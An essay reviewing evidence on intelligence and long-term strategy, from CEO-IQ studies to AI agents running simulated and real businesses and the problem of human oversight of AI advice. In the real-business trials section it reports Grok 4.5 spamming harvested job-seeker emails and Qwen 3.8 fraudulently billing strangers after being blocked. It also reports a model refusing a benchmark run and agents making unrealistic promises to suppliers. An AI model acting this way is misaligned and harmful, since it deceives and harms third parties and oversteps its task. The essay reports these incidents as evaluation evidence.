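Barak and Edelman anticipated the objection that boards choose badly. In a footnote, they allowed that companies might all do better with more intelligent chief executives, but found this implausible given how much companies pay their executives. A firm that spends millions on a leader has a strong reason to look for a more intelligent one if that would help. The argument is reasonable, but it requires boards to be able to tell who would do well, and a chief executive's ten-year record is known too late to help with hiring.

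One reader called the inference from chief executives' IQs the weakest point of the essay, and doubted that anyone could "get any juice out of this data". He thought that competent chief executives were quite intelligent, even if they weren't at the extreme. He also argued that:

- there are many kinds of cognitive ability, only modestly correlated with one another, so the best at one are rarely the best at another
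- experience contributes a great deal to a chief executive's performance
- firms don't reliably choose the people who would perform best.

If anything, he took chief executives' high pay and above-average intelligence as signs that their ability matters.

Kosoy similarly objected that IQ stops being a useful measure somewhere above the average, because people beyond that point have strengths in different areas. She argued that business acumen, charisma and military genius are real talents that a puzzle test may miss.

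Barak replied that he didn't deny that leaders have talent, but thought the best ones combined particular talents with a situation that suited them. Steve Jobs made Apple hugely successful but failed with his other computer company, NeXT. Historians often rank Abraham Lincoln as the best American president, but he might not have handled the Cold War or the energy crisis of the 1970s as well. Kosoy answered that one could say the same of a mathematician who proves a brilliant theorem and then makes no progress on the next problem. Circumstances matter in every field, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

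Barak's examples are a problem for both his argument and his critics'. If success depends on matching a leader to a situation, an AI that could handle many kinds of situation might have an advantage over any particular human. But if success depends mostly on luck, a more capable leader would gain little.

Edelman, speaking only for himself, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said it was very hard to find good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems, and that this was a major reason he was uncertain whether the essay's thesis was true.

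We also can't use human scores to draw conclusions about minds far outside the human range. Under the equation above, someone average in everything else would need to be more than 12 standard deviations above average in intelligence to qualify for a large firm. No human is near that level, so nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far out, flattens or becomes steeper. An AI might also have advantages that IQ scores hardly measure, such as reading far more than any person could.

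### Intelligence and the quality of leadership

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined results from 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 after they adjusted for participants often varying less in intelligence than the general population. This is close to the correlation that reproduces the Swedish scores.

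A correlation of 0.27 means that somebody one standard deviation more intelligent is, on average, 0.27 standard deviations better as a leader. Intelligence would then explain about 7% of the variation in leadership, compared with about 4% of the variation in accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. However, many of the studies measured leadership by who emerged as a group's leader or by how others rated the leader, and few followed a strategy for ten years to see whether it worked.

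In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) studied 379 middle managers whose colleagues had rated their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined. The managers' average IQ was about 111.

The study tested Simonton's 1985 theory that people follow leaders who are somewhat more intelligent than they are, but struggle to understand or identify with leaders who are much more intelligent. If the theory is right, the peak would come at a higher level of intelligence in a group of physicists than in a typical office. The decline therefore reflects how colleagues see very intelligent leaders, whose plans may still be excellent. This perception puts a chief executive who has to win people over at a disadvantage, but a firm could have a brilliant planner work on the strategy and somebody else present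 it.

*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems at first to contradict Adams and colleagues. Among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army test, average ability rose with income up to about 60,000 euros a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in income.

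Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how intelligent people are at each income, while Adams and colleagues looked at how much chief executives earn at each level of intelligence. Both results could be true, for example, in a town where every extra IQ point raises a person's salary by 1% and a few residents, chosen at random, inherit a business that earns a million euros a year. The highest earners would have average intelligence, because most of them inherited their business, but an extra IQ point would still raise everyone else's salary by 1%.

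The plateau may also be specific to Sweden or to the way Keuschnigg and colleagues measured income. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found no such plateau in Norway or Finland.

### Complex jobs and simulated towns

According to the classic evidence, intelligence test scores predict job performance better in managerial jobs than in routine ones. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation between general mental ability and job performance of 0.58 in managerial and professional work, an average of 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity, and 0.23 in unskilled work. If intelligence were less useful for strategy than for simpler work, the correlation might be lower in managerial jobs than in routine ones.

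These figures are probably too high. Employers can rate only the people they hire, who tend to differ less in ability than applicants do. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much, and they reduced the overall estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. In 2024, Sackett and other colleagues combined 113 studies from this century and estimated the correlation at only 0.22.

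If the same correction applied to every kind of job, intelligence would still matter most in complex ones, but we can't assume the correction is the same. Complex jobs can also have short horizons. A surgeon, for example, often learns within days whether an operation succeeded. The ratings in these studies usually come from supervisors, who can judge a manager's work this year but not its effect on the firm ten years later.

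The psychologist Dietrich Dörner tried to study long-term planning in the laboratory. He and his colleagues asked 48 people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town whose economy involved about 2,000 connected variables. Each person governed for ten simulated years over eight sessions. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it, but their intelligence scores predicted their performance poorly.

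In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner described other differences between the successful and unsuccessful mayors. The successful ones asked more often why things happened and tested their assumptions. The unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to another, or to concentrate on a minor problem they knew how to solve. Asking why and testing assumptions might help with long-term planning without being what an intelligence test measures.

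But Dörner's participants had only a vague instruction to look after the town's well-being, and each governed it only once. Luck and different ideas about what the town needed could have hidden much of the benefit of intelligence. If the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing were 0.6, but half the variance in the final scores were noise, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. In a small experiment, it could easily come out much lower by chance.

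Later experiments generally found a stronger relationship. *Complex Problem Solving and Intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. The correlation was strongest in tests that gave people several small artificial systems to control instead of one large simulation. This could mean that intelligence helps less as a system becomes larger and more realistic, or that several short tests measure skill more reliably than one long one.

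A company's results over ten years depend on recessions, rivals and inventions as well as on its strategy. This weakens the correlation between a chief executive's intelligence and the company's results, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average benefit of intelligence. If greater intelligence adds 10 million dollars to a firm's expected value, it adds the same amount whether luck changes the result by 20 million or by 2 billion. In the second case, we would need to observe far more firms to detect the effect.

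### How much difference a leader makes

A chief executive's intelligence is unlikely to matter much unless chief executives have a substantial effect on their firms. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated the size of this effect in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, firms compete for talented executives, and the largest firms hire the best because the same percentage improvement is worth more to them. They used the sizes of American firms and the pay of their chief executives to infer how much talent differs among chief executives.

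"Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?" (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimates that replacing a firm's chief executive, ranked 250th in talent, with the most talented one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, although the top executive earns more than six times as much. Such a small difference in talent can still be worth paying for when a firm is very valuable. At a company worth 100 billion dollars, 0.016% is 16 million dollars.

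Gabaix and Landier compared people who had already risen to the top of the profession, so we would expect them to be similar. Their finding therefore supports the view that capable humans are all close to the best possible less strongly than it seems to. We can't use their estimate to predict how well an ordinary manager, or someone far better than the best current chief executive, would do the job. They also infer talent from pay, which doesn't work if boards can't recognise the best leaders or if executives have too much influence over their own pay.

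*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish records to study how firms performed while their chief executives were in hospital. Profits and investment fell when the chief executive was away, but hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect. Chief executives therefore seem to matter, but the effect may not depend on their ability, because a firm can suffer when nobody is there to sign contracts and settle disputes, even if any competent person could have done the job equally well.

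In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. People often remove a leader because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth afterwards may have little to do with the new leader. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, mainly in autocracies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country 16% richer after ten years.

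This large, long-term effect counts against the idea that the future is too unpredictable for leadership to matter. But Jones and Olken didn't measure what made some leaders better. An autocrat can do enormous damage by starting a war or seizing farms, and avoiding such mistakes may take restraint more than intelligence. The difference between leaders was also much less visible in democracies, where parliaments and courts can block a leader's worst ideas and some of the best.

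## AI agents running simulated companies

Researchers can rerun a simulated company's ten-year strategy with a more intelligent player in charge, which nobody can do with a real company. They give every player the same market and starting money, and compare the results.

The horizon claim is about the difference between stronger and weaker agents, so the fact that many AI agents go bankrupt in these simulations is not evidence for it on its own. If a strong agent finishes 20% ahead of a weak one after 50 days but only 5% ahead after 500, that supports the claim, even if both agents get rich. If both go bankrupt at either length, we learn nothing about the claim. Researchers also need to measure ability separately, because otherwise the "stronger" agent is just whichever one made more money.

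### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and the agent's score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

Each simulated week, the agent writes code that calls on 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising or negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database of sales, cancellations and support requests. The market has 26 groups of customers. Each customer subscribes if the product seems better than the minimum quality they will accept at that price. The agent never sees these minimums or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from who signs up, who cancels and what people post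 on a simulated social network.

Advertising and research cost money immediately, but the benefits usually come later, because customers pay only on billing days and research projects take an unpredictable time to finish. Rivals also keep making customers more demanding, and can copy part of any general improvement to the product. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder for them to copy.

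Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. They published results in June 2026 and revised them substantially in July. In the June version, three models beat a simple program that uses no AI. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives their best results as $47.2 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. In the July revision, no model beat the program, which ended with $15.8 million. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million.

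The reason for the drop is unclear. The June figure wasn't a reliable measure of Fable 5 alone, because the model refused to continue one run and Opus 4.8 handled some of its requests in the other two, according to Chen and colleagues' project page. The program's score was the same in both versions, which suggests that the market hadn't become harder, at least in the parts the program uses.

Chance could also explain much of the change, since results varied enormously between runs of the same model. The table gives some of the June results.

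| Model | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 0 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 2 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $390,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $70,000 | 2 | 282 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0 | 3 | 145 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 | 28 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each finished above the starting $1 million in only one of three runs, so a typical run with either model lost money. Their averages were still high. Opus 4.8 would have averaged $9.3 million even if its other two runs had ended with nothing. An investor with money in many such firms would profit from that average, but a founder with only one firm would probably lose money.

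Among the Claude models, those that generally do better on other tests also did better here. The dollar gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was far larger than the gains between earlier models, so these results show no sign of diminishing returns. But the comparison uses the best of three runs, and the July revision shows how much such figures can change.

### What the better agents did

Chen and colleagues looked for skills that set the successful agents apart. In the June runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group of customers. Most models spent less than 20% on the best of the five channels, which is less than they would have spent on average by choosing at random. The agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and Opus 4.8 had the smallest average error in the first four weeks.

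The successful agents also experimented more. GPT-5.5 studied past negotiations to work out what large customers would pay, and Opus 4.8 wrote a simulation of the company's future income. Opus 4.7 instead responded to setbacks by repeatedly cutting spending, which kept the company in business but prevented it from growing.

This is some evidence that forecasting and exploration help over 500 days, but the measures are crude. They compare two or three successful models with the average of the rest, and one counts how often an agent wrote the word "if" in its notes.

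Some failures may have more to do with memory than with judgement. At the start of each simulated week, the testing software erased the record of the agent's actions, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes it had written. A human chief executive who had to rely on notes alone each week might also struggle to follow a strategy. The software matters in other ways too, as the agents acted less often and did worse when Chen and colleagues ran the models inside the coding products Claude Code and Codex.

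Final cash is also an odd measure of a company's success. In its best run, Opus 4.8 decided to cut costs and collect what money it could, and it lost all its customers partway through. It still ended with more cash than GPT-5.5, which kept its customers throughout. An owner who wanted the highest market value in ten years would probably prefer the company that still had customers.

### The program that beat the models

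The simple program sets its prices at the start and never changes them. It spends fixed amounts on advertising and product development for one group of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates with large customers.

This program had two advantages that no agent had, so its success may not be another example of the pattern Barak and Edelman would expect, in which simple rules beat elaborate planning.

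Chen and colleagues gave it the simulator's table of results, so it knew which advertising channel worked best, whereas the agents had to spend money to find out.

The program also had an advantage because its settings were tested in advance. Chen and colleagues ran each of 24 combinations of prices, spending levels and other settings for the full 500 days in the same simulated world that the agents later faced, and reported the best one. If 24 strategies are equally good and their results differ only by luck, the best result will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. They scored the agents on the best of three runs, which by luck alone will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

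A fairer test would tune the program in one simulated world and run it in another, without the hidden table. It could also let the agents rehearse. The agents already write code, so a capable one might write a similar program itself and improve on it.

### How much room is left

Chen and colleagues estimate that an ideal strategy could end with about $2.2 billion. The best July run ended with $12.6 million, or 0.6% of that, which seems to leave a lot of room for more intelligent agents. The gap looks smaller in doublings, since going from $1 million to $12.6 million takes 3.7 doublings and reaching $2.2 billion takes 11.1.

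The estimate is a rough calculation, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a strategy that anyone could carry out. They add up what the company would earn if it won and kept every available customer at the highest price each group would pay, subtract the costs, and cut the result by about half to allow for delays and other difficulties. The calculation assumes that all ten kinds of research project start on the first day. Research costs $9.2 million in total and the company has only $1 million, so the true maximum could be much lower.

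There is still good reason to think that agents with better strategies could far outperform the program in this simulated market, because it sells to only one of 26 customer groups. Large business customers account for about 70% of the income in the estimate, and the program sells to none of them.

These results don't directly test the human-ceiling claim, because they include no human players. It is unknown whether an experienced chief executive would make $100 million or go bankrupt in the first year.

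### Fifty days and five hundred

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. In the June results, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Most models therefore have trouble running the company even when they don't have to plan far ahead. Removing the competitor made the task much easier, so much of the difficulty comes from having to respond to a changing market.

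The 50-day version is less useful for comparing strong and weak agents. The company bills its customers every 30 days, so it has little time to recover the money it spends on winning them. In its best July run, Fable 5 had only $626,000 left on day 30 because it had spent heavily on advertising and development. Over the next 470 days, its cash grew about twentyfold. An agent that had spent almost nothing would have had more cash on day 30 but much less on day 500.

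Compound growth also makes a widening gap between two agents' companies hard to interpret. A company that turns $1 million into $12.6 million over 71 weeks grows by about 3.6% a week on average. If one agent's company grows by 4% a week and another's by 3%, the first has 7% more money after seven weeks and about twice as much after 71, even though its advantage in weekly growth hasn't changed. Barak and Edelman could reply that the extra percentage point would fade in a real market as conditions changed. Researchers could check whether it fades in the simulation by comparing the agents' growth rates early and late in the run.

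So CEO-Bench doesn't yet provide the comparison needed to test the horizon claim, which would require several models of known ability, many runs of each, and several simulation lengths, all long enough for investments to pay off. The July revision includes models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

### Newer models and the battery company

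Business schools have long taught with simulated companies, so some of these simulations come with records of how people did. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on one called Back Bay Battery and compared them with 249 earlier MBA students. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald disguised the names in the exercise so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

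Scores rose with newer models until early 2025, then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below both those four models and the students, although they do better than the earlier four on most other tests.

This is the best evidence in any of these simulations that greater general ability can fail to improve strategy. The newer models made high profits, but they failed at goal setting by concentrating on the established technology and investing too little in the new one. Allen and McDonald think this preference for the established technology explains part of the decline.

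How bad the failure looks depends on how the score weights its three parts, which are total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the last period. Take two hypothetical companies, with results measured in standard deviations from the average. Company A scores +1 for profit, 0 for revenue and −1.5 for the new technology, while company B scores 0, 0 and +0.5. If the parts count equally, B wins 0.17 to −0.17. If profit counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, A wins 0.3 to 0.1. An owner who planned to close the company after the eighth period should prefer A.

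Most owners would want the company to continue, which is a good reason to count the new technology. The technology's revenue in the last period is a rough guide to what the company will earn later. CEO-Bench counts only the cash in hand on the last day, so an agent that neglects the future for current profit could do well on CEO-Bench and badly on the other test.

The exercise may also reward familiarity with a particular theory. One of its creators, Clayton Christensen, was famous for arguing that successful companies neglect new technologies until it is too late. A student who has just read his work has a good idea of what to do, even without unusual foresight. In some real industries, the promising new technology never becomes profitable and the company that ignored it does best.

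The human comparison is also less direct than it looks, because the students' scores come from past classes. Their average is a low standard for testing the human-ceiling claim. A better test would use the best students or experienced executives.

The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so we can't tell whether the decline continued. If it did, a human might easily correct it by telling the AI to put a fixed share of the budget into the new technology. That would fit Barak and Edelman's picture of a company in which a person sets the aim and AI pursues it.

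### A year of selling snacks

Newer models have done better at running a simulated vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, stocks the machine and sets prices for a simulated year. These were the top average balances over five runs in September 2026:

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
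| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

At this length, GPT-6 Astra finished with about 60% more money than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap much larger than the margins of error. Claude Opus 5 was hardly ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

Most decisions in a simulated year have quick results. An agent that orders too many crisps can see the mistake in its stock within weeks and order fewer next time. Chen and colleagues point out that once an agent has found good suppliers and products, its money grows fairly steadily through repeated restocking and sales. The year is therefore a long series of short tasks, more like the chains of steps in METR's measurements than a ten-year strategy. Chen and colleagues also criticise the use of a language model to play the suppliers, because an agent can get a good price by making unrealistic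 promises.

The two simulations rank some models in opposite orders. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks third in the vending-machine test but lost more than half its money in the June version of CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 did far better than Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench but averaged only about $5,700 in the vending-machine test. Careful spending helps when sales are steady, but when growth requires early losses, it helps to be willing to invest. If both tests measured one general talent for strategy, their rankings would probably agree more closely.

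Performance in a third simulation, *YC-Bench*, is also loosely connected with general ability. The agent runs a start-up that takes on jobs for clients and assigns them to employees. Some clients are dishonest and keep adding work after agreeing on a job. The software keeps only the last 20 turns of the agent's history, so an agent that doesn't write down which clients cheated it will accept their jobs again.

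Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average and never went bankrupt. Gemini 3 Flash, a small, cheap model, ended with a few hundred thousand dollars, while Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt. An agent that forgets to keep a list of bad clients, a task that takes little intelligence, may not benefit from being clever in other ways.

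### What the designers decide

Even a perfect experiment with a simulated company could settle only part of the dispute, because its designers decide how predictable the market is. In CEO-Bench, they chose how often rivals move against the company, how much customers' tastes drift and how random the results of research are. If they made rivals' moves larger and more random, better forecasters would lose some of their advantage, and if they reduced the randomness, those forecasters could plan further ahead.

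A simulation's rules also determine how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish. In CEO-Bench, each day's improvement for a group of customers grows with the logarithm of spending. An agent that spends $5,000 has to raise that to $35,000 to triple the improvement. These diminishing returns to money limit how much an intelligent agent can gain by spending more on one group.

A simulation can show whether agents make good use of the patterns its designers included, but not how many patterns the real economy contains or how long they last. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on both the number of real patterns and how long they last.

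### Businesses with real customers

Several groups have also let AI run real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost another $2,800.

Some of the agents' decisions would have destroyed a company that had to operate for longer. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them large numbers of messages until one recipient complained publicly. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, it began billing strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had never done. The experimenters cancelled the bills immediately. Most of the other agents were inactive much of the time, and one paused for more than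 40 hours straight.

Stronger models have since faced a similar test run by Andon Labs. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), 15 AI-run businesses each started with $1,000, and none had made a profit after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it bought no advertising and didn't try to sell anything. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to bring in revenue ($698), but its businesses lost an average of $203.

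After 77 hours, the model that did nothing was ahead. Fable 5.2 might have overtaken it within a few months or kept losing money. Few people could start a profitable business in three days either, and neither test included human founders. The tests are reasons not to let today's AI run a company unsupervised, but they were too short to be evidence for or against the horizon claim.

In Project Vend, a longer trial that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost and by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. Later that year Anthropic continued the project with newer models, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also given the newer models better tools for tracking stock and customers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement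 came from greater intelligence.

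## Whether a small advantage decides a competition

Researchers score simulated companies on how much money each one makes, but the two firms Barak and Edelman imagined are rivals, so the result depends on which one does better. If the better plan reliably wins, an AI could win nearly every time with plans only slightly better than a human's.

Extra intelligence has an absolute return, which is how much it improves the plan, and a relative return, which is how much it raises the chance of beating a rival. Even if capable humans were within 5% of the best possible long-term strategy, an AI that closed the gap might drive them out of business.

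### How strongly a contest rewards skill

Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If A has ability a and B has ability b, A wins with probability

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where m measures how strongly the contest rewards ability over luck. When m is 0, the contest is a coin toss. The table gives A's chance of winning for three sizes of advantage.

| m | A is 5% better | A is 50% better | A is twice as good |
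|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50.5% | 54% | 57% |
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 88% | 97% |
| 20 | 73% | 99.97% | almost 100% |

Suppose two equally able firms compete for a licence worth $1 billion, and one of them improves its plan by 5%. The improvement is worth about $12 million to that firm if m is 1 and about $226 million if m is 20.

The formula follows if each side's result is its ability multiplied by a random factor for luck, the larger result wins, and luck has a suitable distribution. In that case, m is 20 when luck typically changes a result by about 6%, and 1 when luck typically multiplies or divides it by about 3.6. Doubling the spread of luck (on a logarithmic scale) halves m. If m was 20, this would reduce the chance of winning with a 5% advantage from 73% to 62%.

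The value of m also depends on what a and b measure. The Elo formula for chess ratings has the same form, so Thompson and colleagues' estimate of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power implies that m is about 0.6. A program with 5% more computing power than its opponent would score only 50.7%. A small advantage does not guarantee a win at chess, and engines easily beat human players because the gap in ability is enormous.

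### Where business, politics and war lie

Nobody has measured m for long-term strategy, and it probably varies widely even within business. In high-speed trading, the first order to arrive gets the trade, so a trader who is faster by a millionth of a second can win almost every time. Two supermarkets in the same town are more likely to split the customers, with the slightly better one getting slightly more.

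Because an election has a single winner, a small advantage can decide it, but such an advantage usually adds little to a campaign's chance of winning. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so almost any improvement in Al Gore's campaign there could have changed the result. But nobody could have known beforehand that the margin would be so small. If luck typically moves the margin by 4 percentage points, a campaign that gains 0.2 points in an even race raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52%.

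War seems to be noisier still, at least when we measure ability by material strength. Ivan Arreguín-Toft found in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that the stronger side won about 71% of wars since 1800 in which it was at least ten times as strong, measured by population and armed forces. In Tullock's formula, that makes m about 0.4 or less. The estimate is rough, partly because weak countries seldom start wars they are certain to lose. Arreguín-Toft also found that the weaker side won most of the wars in which it fought differently from its opponent, such as by using guerrilla tactics against a conventional army. So strategy can matter a lot in war, but thinking of guerrilla tactics doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

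One reader objected to Barak and Edelman that a competitor often needs to be only "one step ahead" to win the whole prize, and gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Something like this happened in June 1944, when Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel and German forecasters missed it. The Allies' advantage came largely from more weather reports from the Atlantic. It was also an advantage of a day or two, at a range where good forecasts were possible. If neither army can forecast the weather a month ahead, being the slightly better forecaster doesn't help at that range.

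Large bets are a poor way to exploit a slight advantage in prediction, although the same reader argued that they can make it decisive. Suppose a gambler wins 51% of even-money bets. If she stakes 2% of her money each time, it typically grows by about 22% over 1,000 bets, but if she stakes half, she will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

Small advantages add up through repetition. When m is 1, a firm with a 5% advantage wins 51.2% of contests and has a 78% chance of winning the majority of 1,001 independent ones. A retailer sets thousands of prices a week, so a slightly better pricing system will reliably come out ahead. But a firm may choose its ten-year strategy only once a decade, so luck can easily decide the result. The relative return to a small advantage is therefore likely to be greatest in short, frequent tasks, where the human-led firm can also use AI.

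Buyers may all choose the better product even when it is only a little better. A reader suggested to Barak and Edelman that training AIs on long-term goals might give them only as much advantage over short-term AIs as 50% more computing power would, and that almost everyone might still use them. In chess, a program with 50% more computing power would score only about 56% against the original, but a customer choosing between the two at the same price would have no reason to buy the weaker one. The reader thought that short-term AIs could still become the norm if developers and regulators agreed that long-term ones were more dangerous.

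### What one executive can take in

The reader who used the Amazon example suggested to Barak and Edelman some things that an AI chief executive might find in records a human has no time to read. It might learn from users' clicks how to target advertisements and prices better, or notice that two divisions could help each other. For instance, one division's lorries might be returning empty from a city where another division is hiring lorries, which a summary of either division's results wouldn't show.

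A human chief executive could have an AI assistant read both sets of records and write her a one-sentence recommendation. Even a very short summary can contain everything she needs to make a decision. To choose between five strategies, for example, she needs only the expected value of each. But as the reader warned, whoever calculates those values has in effect made the choice.

If she weighs the evidence herself instead, her limited reading time is less of a disadvantage the better the assistants choose what she reads. If they can pick out the thousand most important pages each day, reading another 99,000 would add much less than reading those. But if they can't tell which pages are important, she may never see the ones she needs.

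A limited capacity to make decisions probably harms a human-led firm least in long-term strategy. An executive who reads twenty pages before each decision can make fifty decisions a day, while a large retailer might benefit from millions, such as setting a separate price for every product in every shop. She has to delegate nearly all of these to people or AI. A ten-year strategy involves far fewer decisions, so she has time to read about each one, though she still depends on somebody to notice that a decision is needed.

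When Vanessa Kosoy made a similar argument, Barak replied that short-term AIs would make up for people's limited memory and speed. Kosoy doubted that people could get this help so easily, because even short-term goals are hard to specify. A company that asks its AI to "prevent hacking" has to define hacking, and a government would find it even harder to define a successful defence against biological weapons. Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, since experts already catalogue and score security flaws.

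### Checking an AI's advice

Human control also depends on whether a leader can judge advice that she couldn't have produced herself. Barak and Edelman think she often can, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. Humans took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates, whose brains are no better than the ancient Greeks'.

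In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify the solution to a very large class of problems by questioning a far more powerful machine that it doesn't trust. For example, the checker can confirm who wins from a given position in Hex without searching the enormous tree of possible moves. But the method requires exact rules, which no one has for how competitors and customers will behave over ten years.

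One reader compared the situation to laypeople overseeing senior software engineers who are building Amazon but care only about looking good that day. The engineers would propose tests of one another's work and argue about what the results meant. The reader told Barak and Edelman that people get good results from experts mainly by building trust over long periods, and that a layperson has little chance of settling a dispute between two senior engineers. A manager can check the simple measures Barak favours, such as a website's loading time, without understanding the code, but these measures work less well for a strategy whose benefits won't appear for years.

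People may also refuse to follow an AI leader even if it would do a better job. Barak pointed out that voters choose presidents largely for whether they seem to share the voters' interests, and he expected an AI to face the kind of prejudice that forces members of some groups to be "twice as good" to get the same job. If boards and voters demand such a large margin, they will never put an AI with a small advantage in charge. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human or work through one, and that plenty of people would volunteer in return for money and status. She added that public reluctance offers less protection as sceptics persuade more people not to worry about AI.

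### Teams of people and AI

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, Garry Kasparov helped start "advanced chess", in which players may consult an engine. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had engines, apparently because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and when.

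According to Barak and Edelman, human-engine teams consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They mention no major tournament of this kind since the program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, and presume that the human would now be unnecessary. A lack of tournaments is weak evidence, but it fits the results in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think for days about a move. Nearly all top-level games there now end in draws, so anything people still contribute seldom affects the result.

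The tournament in which people and models ranked new ventures supports the same conclusion. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the real results, and the best model's had a correlation of 0.74. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the two rankings, the correlation was 0.67, so adding the investor's ranking made the model's worse. Combining two strong models gave 0.77, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

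Giving the investor less weight would hardly have helped. If we treat the rankings as ordinary correlated scores, these three figures imply that even with the best weighting, the combined ranking's correlation would have been less than 0.01 higher than the model's alone. The investor's ranking apparently added almost no useful information to the model's.

Csaszar and colleagues describe an "augmentation trap", in which letting a person make the final decision can add errors when a model is much better than people at a well-defined task. However, they combined the rankings afterwards, so the investor and the model never discussed the ventures. They also say the pattern may not hold over longer horizons, with richer information, or where the result depends on what the evaluator does next. A chief executive's choice of a ten-year strategy meets all three conditions.

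*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than the stronger one when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. They also tended to do worse on decision tasks, and did better when creating something, such as a text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested much weaker AI than today's.

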